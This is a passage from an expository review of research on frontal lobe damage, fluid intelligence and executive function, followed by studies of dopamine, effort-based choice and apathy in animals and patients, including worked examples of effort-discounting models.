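Suppose the trial started on the left, the sign is a plus, and the last three pairs are B–M, 4–7 and R–T. The correct response is "M, T." Someone who neglects the sign keeps reading the left side and says "B, R."

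Some people ignored the sign on trial after trial, although they kept reading out letters and could say what the plus and minus meant when the experimenter asked. Forgetting the rule or giving up on the task therefore cannot explain their errors. Patients with frontal damage often made this error, and among healthy people it was closely linked to *g*.

*Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (2012) provides detailed figures for healthy people. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues taught 88 adults two computer tasks, one with pictures of animals and one with colored shapes. Each task had five rules about which response to make to which display. The researchers showed participants an explanation of each rule for 30 seconds, then quizzed them until they got every rule right. During the task, a new display appeared every 2.3 seconds.

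Despite this preparation, the average score was only 56%. Duncan and colleagues counted a rule as neglected if a person responded correctly on fewer than a quarter of the trials that called for it. By that standard, people neglected 28% of the rules. In 65% of those cases, they could still describe the rule correctly at the end.

Scores on the rule tasks correlated at 0.57 with the Culture Fair test. Four standard tests of short-term memory had correlations between 0.35 and 0.45. When Duncan and colleagues left out every rule that a person had described wrongly at the end, the correlation stayed at 0.57, so poor memory for the rules was not what produced it. Measurement error weakens any correlation, and the usual correction divides it by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities:

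0.57 / √(0.87 × 0.79) ≈ 0.69

Some of these failures may not be neglect in the strict sense. A slow person might know which rule applied but run out of time, and the researchers say the cutoff of a quarter is arbitrary. Still, a substantial part of what the Culture Fair test measures seems to be the ability to put a new set of rules into practice.

### Rules that nobody has to use

In 2008, Duncan's group reported that people neglected a given rule more often when the instructions contained more rules, even if they knew that the extra ones would not apply to the next block of trials. Suppose two people are about to do the same letter task, but one has also heard the rules for a number task and knows that she will not need them yet. She is more likely to ignore the plus sign, although both people see the same things and have to do the same task.

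The limit is therefore not on how much a person can handle from moment to moment. Duncan and colleagues propose that people turn instructions into a *mental control program*, which separates the parts of a task and specifies when each one applies. The more rules the program has to include, the more likely it is that one drops out, even though the person still remembers it. Matrix puzzles also require a new series of mental steps, which would explain why people who neglect rules tend to do badly on them.

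Like some patients, healthy people in these experiments repeated an instruction correctly and then ignored it, and they did so more often if their fluid intelligence was low. A patient's ability to repeat an instruction is therefore weak evidence that their reasoning is intact and that they lack only the will to act. Goal neglect is a poor model for Habib's silent professor, however, because people who neglect the plus sign keep working on the rest of the task. They have trouble organizing their behavior rather than starting it.

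### Subtracting the effect of fluid intelligence

Since fluid intelligence helps people with nearly every mental test, patients who have lost some of it should also do worse on tests of executive function. To find out whether they have any further problem, researchers compare them with healthy people of equal fluid intelligence. In practice they usually make the comparison with a statistical adjustment:

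adjusted gap = raw gap − (slope × fluid deficit)

The slope is the average rise in the task score for each extra point of fluid intelligence. Suppose patients score 1.5 points below healthy people on a planning test and 12 points below on a fluid intelligence test, and the slope is 0.1. Their lower fluid intelligence then accounts for 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 points of the planning gap and leaves 0.3 unexplained. That 0.3 could be a real deficit or chance, and telling which depends on how many people took the tests and how much their scores varied.

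This adjustment can remove too little, because an imprecise fluid test makes the slope look flatter than it is. If the researchers measured a slope of 0.08 instead of 0.1, they would subtract only 0.96 points and leave 0.54, so part of an ordinary fluid deficit would look like a separate planning problem.

Adjusting for fluid intelligence can also remove too much of the planning deficit, because it treats weak reasoning as the cause of the poor planning score. A patient who is slow to start or stops halfway may do badly on both a timed reasoning test and a planning test for that reason. The adjustment would then attribute a loss of drive to low intelligence. This is a serious possibility for the patients in this report.

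### Which deficits remain

Roca, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, made this adjustment for 44 patients with frontal damage, mostly from tumors and strokes, and 33 healthy people. The groups were similar in age, and both had an estimated IQ of about 110 before the patients' brain damage. For the British participants, the estimate came from a reading test in which people pronounce irregularly spelled words, a skill that usually survives brain damage. On the Culture Fair test, taken after the damage, the patients averaged 91 and the healthy people 104.

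The first two rows of this table come from those groups. The rest come from a second experiment with 21 of the patients and 25 other healthy people.

| Test | Patients | Healthy people | Significant difference after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin card sorting, errors | 12.9 | 8.0 | No |
| Verbal fluency, words in three minutes | 34.1 | 42.1 | No |
| Iowa Gambling Task, good choices minus bad | −1.2 | 13.8 | No |
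| Hotel task, seconds from the ideal division of time | 585 | 319 | Yes |
| Faux Pas, score out of 20 | 17.5 | 19.1 | Yes |
| Explaining proverbs, score out of 3 | 1.8 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Hayling test, score out of 6 | 3.9 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Go–no go, score out of 3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | Yes |

The Hotel task is a more realistic version of Shallice and Burgess's Six Elements test. The person has 15 minutes to try five jobs, such as compiling bills and proofreading, and must also press a button to open and close the garage doors at set times. There is not enough time to finish the jobs, so the best plan is to spend three minutes on each. The score is the total deviation from three minutes across the five jobs. Someone who spent the whole time sorting coins would be 12 minutes over on that job and 3 minutes under on each of the other four, and so would score 24 minutes. The patients averaged nearly 10 minutes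 and the healthy people a little over 5.

In the Faux Pas test, people read short stories and judge whether a character has unintentionally said something hurtful. In the Hayling test, they finish a sentence with a word that makes no sense there. In the go–no go test, they tap the table when the examiner taps once and do nothing when the examiner taps twice.

Roca and colleagues conclude that reduced fluid intelligence entirely explains the deficits in card sorting and fluency. The published averages, spreads and correlations support this better for card sorting than for fluency. By a rough calculation from those figures, the patients' lower fluid intelligence accounts for about 4.2 of their 4.9 extra errors in card sorting, but only about 4.5 words of their 8-word shortfall in fluency. The remaining 3.5 words could be chance or a real deficit that the study was too small to confirm.

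Other researchers think the deficit is real. Chan, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, found that frontal patients still did worse than healthy people on fluency and on the Stroop test after adjustment for fluid intelligence. Patients with left frontal damage also did worse on both tests than patients with right frontal damage, although the two groups did not differ significantly in fluid intelligence. *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex* likewise argues that fluency cannot be reduced to fluid intelligence. Roca, Manes and colleagues (2014) therefore seem to go too far in *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* when they repeat that fluid intelligence "entirely" explains frontal deficits in fluency.

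Habib's professor never found the first rule on a test similar to the card-sorting one. He may have failed because he did not think of possible rules without help, but the group card-sorting data make lower fluid intelligence a more likely explanation than it seemed from his case alone. His "high level" of intellect may have included a good deal of old knowledge.

The gambling result is also relevant to Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis. Patients whose damage included the lower medial frontal region did no worse at the task than the other frontal patients, and the group's deficit was no longer significant after adjusting for fluid intelligence. Roca and colleagues suggest that a specific problem with risky decisions might be clearer in patients with ventromedial damage on both sides, like many of those in Bechara's studies.

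### One ability or an average of several?

A fluid intelligence score might reflect a single process that many tasks need, or it might be an average of several separate executive functions. If it is an average, losing one of those functions would lower the score by definition.

Roca and colleagues explain how patients could help decide between these views. Suppose the fluid score is just the average of planning and switching. If a patient's planning falls from 100 to 80 and their switching stays at 100, their fluid score falls to 90. A typical healthy person with a fluid score of 90 would have about 90 on both, so the patient should be worse than that person at planning but *better* at switching.

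The researchers did not find this mirror-image pattern in their frontal patients. They admit that its absence does not rule out the second view, because current tests may not isolate the separate functions well enough, and if a fluid score averages many functions, the advantage in each spared function would be small.

### Which damage lowers fluid intelligence?

Brain scans show that the same frontal and parietal regions become active when healthy people do many different kinds of demanding tasks. Duncan calls these regions the *multiple-demand network* and believes that fluid intelligence depends on them. In *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010) tested this idea in 80 patients with damage to the cortex. Patients with more damage to the network had lost more fluid intelligence, while damage outside it did not predict any loss.

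Parts of the network lie right next to regions that process language, so damage to language might have caused the loss. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, examined this possibility in the same 80 patients:

1. They used 33 healthy people to work out how age and reading ability predict scores on the Culture Fair test and a letter puzzle.
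2. They predicted each patient's scores before the injury and subtracted these from the actual scores to estimate the loss.
3. They used brain scans of 63 healthy people to map how likely each point in the brain is to belong to the multiple-demand network, and scans of 220 to make a similar map for language.
4. They laid each patient's damage over the maps and added up the probabilities. A damaged cubic centimeter with a probability of 0.5 counted as half a cubic centimeter of lost network.

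The loss of fluid intelligence correlated at −0.30 with damage to the multiple-demand network and at only 0.04 with damage to the language network. After adjustment for fluid intelligence, only language network damage predicted poor verbal fluency scores (−0.28). This is a double dissociation between reasoning and language, and further evidence that fluency depends on more than fluid intelligence. But a correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in patients' losses, so the amount of damage to the multiple-demand network would poorly predict how well a particular patient can reason.

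Cipolotti and colleagues studied a larger sample and reached a different conclusion. They gave the 12 puzzles in the first set of Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices to 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and 165 healthy people. Healthy people solved 8.7 on average. Patients with damage outside the frontal lobes solved 8.1, which was not significantly lower. Patients with left frontal damage solved 7.7, and those with right frontal damage solved 6.5.

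Among patients with right frontal damage, 43% scored more than 1.5 standard deviations below the healthy average, compared with 22% of those with left frontal damage. About 7% of healthy people would score that low if scores were normally distributed. Patients with damage to the multiple-demand network did no worse than patients without such damage, and the amount of damage to the network did not predict their scores.

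### Why the two teams disagree

Woolgar and colleagues estimated how much of the network each patient had lost, while Cipolotti and colleagues calculated what share of each patient's damage fell inside it. On the second measure, an injury of 2 cubic centimeters entirely within the network would score 100%. An injury of 50 cubic centimeters, with 10 inside the network, would score only 20%, although it destroys five times as much of the network. Such a measure could easily miss an effect of the amount lost.

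The comparison of patients with and without network damage is not very sensitive either, because only 23 of the 176 patients with usable scans had no such damage. When Cipolotti and colleagues examined the parts of the network separately, damage to one part in the right frontal lobe did predict lower scores. Their evidence against the network working as a single unit is therefore stronger than their evidence against a role for each of its parts.

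Cipolotti's team also makes good criticisms of the 2010 study. Among its 44 patients with purely frontal damage, the link between network damage and loss of fluid intelligence was no longer significant once the analysis included the amount of damage outside the network. Only nine patients had purely parietal damage. Network damage strongly predicted the loss of fluid intelligence in those nine, but Cipolotti's team found almost no relationship in their own larger parietal group.

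The patients differed as well. Both teams left out people with obvious language problems, but Cipolotti's team also set minimum scores on tests of naming and perception. That made the matrix puzzles a fairer test of reasoning, but it may have excluded some of the people with the worst parietal damage. Cipolotti's patients took the tests eight or nine months after their injuries, on average, whereas Woolgar's took them at least two years after.

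The choice of test may explain why the right side seemed more important. Three of the 12 Raven puzzles accounted for most of the difference in scores between patients with left and right frontal damage, and an obvious way to approach all three is to see how a visual pattern progresses. In an earlier study by the same group, left but not right frontal damage lowered scores on a verbal reasoning test. The right frontal lobe may matter more for some kinds of reasoning puzzle than for fluid intelligence as a whole, although Cipolotti and colleagues also linked right frontal damage to errors on the Hayling test, which uses words.

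The last major difference is the mapping method. Woolgar's team chose a network they already had reason to suspect and tested whether damage to it mattered. This approach needs fewer patients, but it cannot find an important region outside that network. Cipolotti's team searched the whole brain, but strokes follow the arteries and often destroy the same neighboring regions together. A simple map can therefore wrongly implicate a region that merely tends to be damaged along with the important one.

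To reduce this problem, they represented the brain as a graph, a set of points joined by links. One layer of links recorded how often two points were damaged together, and another recorded how poorly the patients with that damage reasoned. The researchers then used a statistical model to find clusters in each layer. Poor reasoning was associated mainly with right frontal regions and weakly with the right parietal lobe. They also tested the model on simulated deficits with known locations, which it identified more accurately than a standard method did.

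Studies that use broader measures of intelligence often link it to the left hemisphere. Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues (2010), in *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, estimated *g* from many tests in 241 patients and linked it to frontal and parietal cortex and the white matter that connects them. Aron Barbey and colleagues (2012) linked left frontal, parietal and white matter damage to poor scores on measures of general intelligence and executive function, according to HealthDay's *Fronto parietal network plays role in general intelligence*. Cipolotti and colleagues object that the Wechsler scales, which Barbey's team used, are not a specific test of fluid intelligence. Many Wechsler tests are verbal, which alone could shift the results toward the left hemisphere.

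The role of the parietal lobes remains unsettled, but both teams found that frontal damage can lower fluid intelligence. This finding alone makes a high Wechsler IQ unreliable evidence of intact reasoning in a patient with frontal damage.

### Hotel jobs, everyday dilemmas and late switches

The Hotel task was the clearest sign of a problem with organization that fluid intelligence does not explain. Duncan's group followed it up with Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, which compared 32 patients who had damage in various parts of the brain with 30 healthy people. They took three new tests:

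- **Hotel:** a shorter version, with nine minutes for three sorting jobs.
- **Situations:** twelve short stories about everyday life, each followed by a social, an emotional and a practical question with three possible answers.
- **Switch Time:** a series of quick judgments about either a picture or a word. A slight change in the shape of a blue square tells the person to switch from one to the other, after 4, 6 or 12 judgments of the same kind.

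Smith and colleagues designed the last test to examine whether patients fail the Hotel task because they become so absorbed in one job that they forget the others. If so, they should find it harder to switch after a long run than after a short one.

The patients did worse on all three tests. In the Hotel task, their division of time was 335 seconds from the ideal, compared with 158 for healthy people. They took about 10.5 seconds to answer a question about the stories, compared with 7, and made more mistakes. They took 0.66 seconds longer to switch after 12 judgments of the same kind than after 4, while the length of the run made no difference for healthy people. All these differences remained significant after the adjustment for fluid intelligence.

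The Hotel result is too large to be explained by imprecision in the intelligence test. The patients averaged 96 on the Culture Fair test and the healthy people 107. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that each point of fluid intelligence corresponded to about 4 seconds, so the 11-point deficit accounts for about 42 of the 177 seconds between the groups. Even if the true number of seconds per point were twice as high, more than half of the gap would remain.

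The switching result is harder to interpret. The change in the blue square was deliberately easy to miss, so some patients may have overlooked it for a while. The patients were also slower throughout, so they needed more time than healthy people to make 12 judgments on the same task.

Patients who did badly on one of the three tests mostly did not do badly on the others, though they usually should have if all three tests measured one ability to organize behavior. Only one of ten correlations between the patients' scores was significant. The patients with the worst adjusted scores had damage scattered across the brain. In 2010, Roca and colleagues had linked deficits of this kind to damage at the front of the right frontal lobe, but the new study did not confirm this, even among the 14 patients with purely frontal damage.

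Smith and colleagues also found that damage to the multiple-demand network predicted low Culture Fair scores, with a correlation of −0.53. Neither this damage nor damage to the *default mode network* predicted poor performance on the three realistic tests. The default mode network is a set of regions that are often more active when people daydream or imagine a scene than when they concentrate on a task.

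The researchers conclude that complicated tasks are sensitive to brain damage because they have many parts, any of which can fail. One patient might misjudge the time, another might lose track of the instructions, and a third might read slowly. On this view, failing the Hotel task does not mean that someone has lost a separate ability to manage daily life. Calling the remaining deficit "executive" would also be unsafe, since damage outside the frontal lobes can cause it.

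### How much of the paradox is left

The frontal lobe paradox is partly an artifact of measurement. Some patients with a high Wechsler IQ have lost a good deal of fluid intelligence, and a test of fluid intelligence would predict their difficulty with new problems at work or at home. Without a separate fluid score, such a loss can't be ruled out in EVR, despite his IQ of over 130, or in patients who explain a rule perfectly and then break it.

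But the artifact does not explain everything, since fluid intelligence accounted for only about a quarter of the patients' difficulty with the new Hotel task. Many people with frontal damage also reason normally, or close to it. Even in Cipolotti's right frontal group, 57% of the patients scored above the cutoff. Some of them may have fallen from a higher level, but low intelligence does not explain why a patient who solves matrix puzzles as well as most healthy people still cannot divide 15 minutes among five jobs.

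These studies provide much less evidence about drive, because an examiner gave the participants their goals, told them when to start and stayed nearby. Smith's patients worked through seven tests in a session of up to two hours, and most of the patients in the Cambridge studies came from a panel of research volunteers. A man who stays in his chair until someone fetches him is unlikely to join such a panel. The group studies show that reasoning and the organization of behavior are separable to some degree, but the case of the kitchen aide with an average Raven's score is still better evidence than several hundred volunteers that reasoning is separable from the tendency to start anything at all.

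## Experiments on dopamine, effort and reward

Experiments on dopamine give more direct evidence about drive than the group studies do. Researchers can lower drive in an animal or a patient by reducing dopamine, and they can often raise it again within hours. If a patient works hard for a reward one day and refuses it the next, differences in education, memories or brain damage cannot explain the change, because these are the same on both days. But a drug that changes drive may also change how well the patient moves or thinks, so a good experiment has to distinguish these effects.

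### Rats that settle for the smaller meal

The psychologist John Salamone and his colleagues developed a test in which a rat chooses between the two arms of a T-shaped maze. According to *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics*, one arm holds two food pellets and the other holds four behind a vertical barrier that the rat has to climb. Healthy rats usually climb it. After losing dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the main part of the ventral striatum, they mostly walk to the two pellets instead.

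The rats might have forgotten where the larger meal was, stopped caring how much they ate, or become too weak to climb. Two further versions of the test, which *A Neural Circuit Mechanism for the Involvements of Dopamine in Effort-Related Choices* sets out beside the first, make all three explanations unlikely:

| Arm with the large reward | Other arm | Effect of losing dopamine |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Small reward | Rats switch to the small reward |
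| No barrier | Small reward | Hardly any; rats still choose the large reward |
| Barrier | Empty | A mild, temporary drop in climbing |

When no barrier stood in the way, the rats went to the larger reward, so they knew where it was and still preferred it. When the only food was behind the barrier, they climbed over to get it. But when they could easily get a smaller meal, they were less willing to climb for the larger one. In all three versions, the rats were initially slower to start, so the loss of dopamine also had a more general but temporary effect.

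Other experiments give rats a choice between pressing a lever repeatedly for food they like and eating ordinary chow that is freely available in the cage. Le Heron and colleagues report in their review of apathy that dopamine-blocking drugs consistently push rats toward the easier option in both kinds of test. Damage to the frontal cortex can do the same. In *Unilateral medial frontal cortex lesions cause a cognitive decision-making deficit in rats*, every rat chose the larger reward, which took more effort to get, on more than 75% of trials before surgery. Afterward, four groups with brain lesions chose it on fewer than 20% of trials at first, while rats that had a sham operation stayed above 50%.

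The usual interpretation is that dopamine helps an animal overcome its reluctance to exert effort. *A Neural Circuit Mechanism* explores a different interpretation, in which learned values slowly decay unless dopamine signals keep renewing them. On that account, a rat without enough dopamine avoids the barrier because its estimate of the reward beyond it has faded, which is not quite the same as being unwilling to climb. The two accounts predict similar choices in the maze, but they differ on whether the animal still knows what the reward is worth, which matters most for separating drive from knowledge.

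Remembering which arm has more food also requires little intelligence. These experiments show that a rat's preference and memory can survive a loss of effort, but they included nothing comparable to a test of general intelligence.

### Mice that starve beside their food

In 1995 Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter described mice they had genetically altered so that the cells that normally make dopamine could not. The mice looked normal at birth. Within a few weeks they moved, ate and drank less and less, and they starved to death with food in the cage. Daily injections of L-DOPA (called levodopa when used as a medicine), which the brain converts to dopamine, kept them alive. The mice explored and ate for some hours after each injection, then stopped until the next injection.

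A mouse that doesn't eat may dislike food, fail to seek it or be unable to move properly. Palmiter's group tried to separate these possibilities. In 2003 they reported that mice without dopamine still preferred sweetened water to plain water when they drank, so the mice could apparently still enjoy a taste. Earlier, the group had used a virus to restore dopamine production in particular parts of the striatum. Restoring it in the caudate and putamen brought back normal feeding and nest building, while restoring it in the nucleus accumbens brought back exploration. Researchers can therefore restore parts of a mouse's "drive" separately.

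An experiment that Siobhan Robinson and others in the group published in 2005 asked whether such mice could learn without dopamine. An untreated mouse hardly moves, so it cannot explore a maze. The researchers got around this as follows:

1. They gave the mice caffeine instead of L-DOPA before training, which made them active without restoring their dopamine.
2. They trained them in a T-maze with food in one arm.
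3. They later gave the mice L-DOPA and tested them in the same maze.

With dopamine restored, the mice showed that they had learned during the earlier sessions where the food was. Robinson and colleagues concluded that mice need dopamine to seek a reward but not to like it or to learn about it.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the strong evidence that bursts of dopamine signal prediction errors, from which the brain learns, but there are at least two possible explanations. Caffeine blocks the receptors for another chemical, adenosine, on some of the same striatal cells that dopamine acts on, so it may have partly compensated for the missing signal. The mice also needed L-DOPA every day to survive, so their brains had dopamine in the hours between training sessions, when memories become more stable. Even so, the maze experiment shows that a mouse can have knowledge and give no sign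 of it until its dopamine returns. Someone who tested the mouse only in its inactive state would conclude that it had learned nothing.

### Force on request and force for money

In *Disconnecting force from money* (2008), Liane Schmidt and colleagues investigated why people with auto-activation deficit need prompting. They compared 13 people with the condition, all with damage to the striatum and pallidum on both sides, with 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication.

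Everyone squeezed a hand grip in two tasks. In the first, the experimenters told them to squeeze with different levels of force. In the second, they chose how hard to squeeze and could win different amounts of money depending on their force. The researchers also used skin conductance to measure the patients' arousal when they saw how much money was at stake.

The two groups adjusted their force to instructions equally well, and their skin responded similarly to the sums of money. But only the patients with Parkinson's disease squeezed harder for more money; those with auto-activation deficit did not. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the damage disconnects movement from the emotional evaluation of rewards. In terms of the four steps of goal pursuit, the patients with auto-activation deficit seemed to value the larger sum but fail to turn that value into action.

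The instructed task is a valuable control because it shows that neither weak muscles nor trouble grading a squeeze caused the failure. The evidence that the patients still valued rewards normally is weaker. With 13 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference in skin conductance, and the comparison group had a disease that often blunts reactions to reward. Skin conductance also shows only that the body reacted to the money, and it can still react after a person has lost much of the ordinary pleasure in a reward. Habib's two patients, who had lost interest in food, seem to have had trouble valuing rewards as well.

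### KD before and after treatment

The most detailed record of drive returning with a drug is the case of KD, the man who was too apathetic to claim unemployment benefit after strokes in both internal pallidums. Robert Adam and colleagues began testing him nine months after his strokes, when he was 41. They report in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (2013) that his verbal and nonverbal IQs were in the normal range. He was not depressed, and three neurologists found nothing wrong with his movement. But although he had once loved music, he never set up his stereo after moving apartments because he "couldn't be bothered."

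The researchers measured his response to reward with eye movements, which take almost no effort. In the *traffic lights task*, he watched a light turn red, amber and green and then had to look quickly at a target to one side. The reward in pence for a response *t* milliseconds after green was

R = 150e<sup>−t/100</sup>

so looking 100 milliseconds after green earned about 55 pence, and looking after 280 milliseconds earned about 9. A person needs roughly 200 milliseconds to react to a light. To earn the large sums, one therefore has to start preparing the movement during amber and guess when green will come. Looking before green costs 10 pence.

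Healthy men took the gamble more often as the session went on, but KD almost always waited for green. In a second task, participants had to look at targets on the left or right as fast as possible, and only one side was rewarded. Healthy men were slightly faster toward the rewarded side, but KD was not.

He then took a single dose of L-DOPA, continued on it for months, stopped for four weeks, and started ropinirole, a *dopamine agonist*, which acts directly on dopamine receptors:

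| State | Time to look at paying side / other side (milliseconds) | Responses prepared before green | Pence per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy men | 206 / 219 | 42% | 18 |
| KD, untreated | 235 / 236 | 8% | 14 |
| KD, an hour after first L-DOPA | 211 / 238 | Rose from 14% to 43% during the session | Higher than before |
| KD, months on L-DOPA | 206 / 242 | 33% | 23 |
| KD, four weeks without a drug | No significant difference | Much lower again | 14 |
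| KD on ropinirole | 183 / 208 | 45% | 27 |

On L-DOPA, KD moved his eyes faster toward the rewarded side and slightly slower toward the other, so the drug did not simply speed up all his eye movements. Practice cannot easily explain the change, because six healthy men who repeated the traffic lights task after an hour did no better, and KD's sensitivity to reward disappeared when he stopped the drug. Twelve healthy volunteers took the same dose of L-DOPA or a placebo without knowing which, and the drug made no difference to their performance.

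On ropinirole he also talked more spontaneously, took more interest in events and found a job. His score for lack of initiative and interest fell from 8 out of 12 to 4, the top of the normal range.

KD and his doctors knew which drug he was taking, so expectation may have influenced his apathy score and even his search for work. Expectation is less likely to explain the 25-millisecond difference between left and right. He was just as indifferent to reward in the second task, which carried no risk, so a dislike of risk probably doesn't explain why he avoided guessing in the traffic lights task.

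A brain scan showed that KD's supply of dopamine to the striatum was normal, so the drugs were not correcting a shortage. They may have strengthened signals in the parts of the circuit that his strokes had spared. Improvement on a dopamine drug is therefore poor evidence that a dopamine shortage caused the apathy.

### Giving effort a price

KD's tasks examined reward but hardly any effort. To study how people weigh one against the other, researchers use models of *effort discounting*, the fall in a reward's subjective value as the effort needed to get it rises. A simple version is

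V = R − kE²

where R is the reward, E the effort and *k* how heavily effort counts for that person. Squaring the effort means that each extra unit costs more than the last, as when someone is already squeezing near the limit of their strength. A second formula turns value into the probability of accepting an offer:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−V))

The chance of acceptance is 50% for an offer worth zero, and it rises toward 100% as the offer's value increases and falls toward 0% as the value decreases.

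Suppose two people are offered the same reward, R = 6, for the same effort, E = 4. For the first, *k* is 0.2, so V = 6 − 0.2 × 16 = 2.8, and she accepts such offers 94% of the time. For the second, *k* is 0.5, so V = 6 − 0.5 × 16 = −2, and he accepts 12% of the time. Both know how large the reward is and how hard the work is. In the model, raising *k* alone can make an active person inactive without any loss of knowledge or reasoning.

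But one offer cannot reveal why a person refuses. He might also be someone who minds effort no more than she does but gets little out of rewards. To allow for this, we can multiply R by a weight *a*:

V = aR − kE²

With *a* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.2, the same offer is again worth −2, and he accepts it 12% of the time. The two men respond differently to an easy offer of a small reward, R = 2 and E = 1. The man who hates effort accepts 82% of the time, and the man who is indifferent to reward accepts only 55% of the time. A good experiment therefore varies reward and effort independently over many trials.

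### Apples for a squeeze

In *Dopamine enhances willingness to exert effort for reward in Parkinson's disease*, Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues (2015) tested 26 patients twice, about a week apart, once on their usual medication and once after going without it overnight. None was clinically apathetic or depressed.

On each trial, a patient saw a cartoon tree with 1 to 15 apples and a bar showing how hard they would have to squeeze to earn the apples, from 60% to 110% of their maximum. The patient accepted or refused the offer, and had to squeeze after half of the offers they accepted. For each number of apples, the researchers calculated the *indifference point*, the effort at which the patient accepted half the time.

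Averaged over all rewards, the indifference point was about 93% of maximum force on medication and 89% off it. The patients' maximum force was almost the same on both days, and greater improvement in movement with medication did not reliably go with a greater rise in willingness. So the drugs seem to have changed the decision, not just the ability to squeeze. The apples were worth nothing outside the game, though people usually treat imaginary rewards much as they treat real ones.

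For a single apple, patients were willing to exert less effort than healthy people, whether or not they had taken their drugs. For the larger rewards, medicated patients were willing to exert more effort than healthy people, about 103% of their maximum for 15 apples compared with 98%. The drugs therefore did not simply restore normal willingness, and a patient who accepted an offer that required more than his full strength was probably not making a better decision.

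Other studies also found that dopamine affects the force people use as well as the offers they accept. In *The role of dopamine in dynamic effort-reward integration*, participants who took L-DOPA squeezed harder when the reward was high, without being aware of it. *Neurochemical drivers of effort*, a 2026 review, describes people with early Parkinson's disease who squeezed less hard than healthy people, particularly for small rewards. The reduction was larger in those who had lost more dopamine terminals in the putamen.

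### Where apathy and dopamine part ways

If a shortage of dopamine caused apathy in Parkinson's disease, apathetic patients should behave like other patients who have missed their medication, but to a greater degree. Le Heron, Plant and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson's disease*, tested this with 21 apathetic patients, 18 patients without apathy and 32 healthy people. They again tested the patients once on medication and once after a night without it.

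The experiment used an improved version of the apple-tree task. The rewards were small sums of money, and the effort ranged from 10% to 80% of maximum force. Every participant got the same 180 offers, which covered all 36 combinations of six rewards and six levels of effort. In the 2015 task, refusing an offer brought up the next one at once, so patients could finish sooner by refusing. In this version, anyone who refused had to wait as long as the squeeze would have taken.

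| | Apathetic compared with other patients | Off medication compared with on |
|---|---|---|
| Offers accepted | 10 percentage points fewer | 6 percentage points fewer |
| Offers most affected | Small rewards, especially for little effort | Large rewards for a lot of effort |
| Force beyond what an accepted offer required | No difference | Lower, by 2.5% of maximum force |
| How hard the squeezes felt | No difference | No difference |

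Lack of medication and apathy thus led patients to refuse different offers. Without medication, patients turned down hard work for good pay. Apathetic patients did such work about as readily as anyone but turned down easy work for a penny or two. Medication made both groups more willing to work, but the pattern that distinguished the apathetic patients remained.

Everyday life consists largely of easy actions with small rewards, such as picking up a book or phoning a friend. Someone who responds only to large rewards could therefore spend most of the day in a chair and still jump up for something exciting. Relatives who see this may conclude that the person is lazy.

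Le Heron and colleagues interpret the apathetic pattern as a weaker response to reward. This is plausible, but lowering the weight on reward in the simple model above does not produce the pattern. With *k* = 0.2, a large reward for hard work (R = 15, E = 8) is worth 2.2 at full weight, and a person accepts the offer 90% of the time. At half weight it is worth −5.3, and acceptance falls below 1%. The apathetic patients showed no such drop. To fit their choices, apathy would have to reduce the value of small rewards much more than that of large ones, which may well happen but needs a more complicated formula.

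Some of the results were also less clear than the table suggests. A few patients, both apathetic and non-apathetic, accepted more offers *without* their medication. Patients knew whether they had taken their tablets, and knowing this might have affected how energetic they felt. The apathetic patients also had higher depression scores, but low mood does not seem to explain their choices, because sadder patients accepted as many offers as the rest.

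Later research supports the idea that dopamine medication leaves part of the problem untreated. *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment* (2025) gave a similar task to 62 patients on and off medication. Those with depression accepted fewer offers because rewards motivated them less, and medication did not restore their response to reward. In an earlier study, *Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy*, patients' pupils widened when they could win money, but less in those with apathy. Medication increased this reaction by a similar amount in both groups, so the difference between them remained.

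KD is an exception, since dopamine drugs restored a response to reward that he had lost completely. But his apathy came from two small strokes in a brain with a normal dopamine supply, whereas Parkinson's disease also damages cells that make serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine. The same inactivity probably has different chemical causes in different patients.

Medication may not favor selfish goals in particular. In *Dopamine Boosts Motivation for Prosocial Effort in Parkinson's Disease* (2025), 37 patients chose between working for a larger reward and resting for a smaller one. On some trials the reward went to an anonymous stranger. Like healthy people, the patients worked more readily for themselves, but medication made them more willing to work for the stranger relative to themselves.

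### Awakenings

Clinicians had changed patients' drive with dopamine drugs long before researchers measured it in experiments on effort and reward. Between about 1916 and 1927, an epidemic of *encephalitis lethargica*, an inflammation of the brain, left many survivors with severe parkinsonism, and some barely moved or spoke for decades. In 1969 the neurologist Oliver Sacks gave L-DOPA to a group of them at Beth Abraham Hospital in New York. In *Awakenings* (1973) he describes people who began to walk, talk and make plans within days or weeks. For many, the improvement gave way to tics, agitation, insatiable urges or sudden swings between frantic activity and immobility.

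One of these patients, Leonard L., could not speak before treatment and could move little more than his right hand, but he spelled out words on a letter board and wrote book reviews for the hospital magazine. His intelligence clearly predated the L-DOPA. Once treated, he typed an autobiography of about 50,000 words, and later he became so driven and disturbed that the drug had to be stopped.

Yet Leonard L. is a poor example of intelligence without drive. He wrote book reviews one letter at a time, which takes a great deal of drive, and before treatment he chiefly lacked the ability to move. Other survivors told Sacks that they had wanted nothing and thought of nothing, which resembles auto-activation deficit much more closely. The book is also a set of case histories without blinded comparisons, and L-DOPA relieved the patients' rigidity while changing their behavior, so we cannot tell how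 much of each awakening came from regaining movement and how much from regaining drive.

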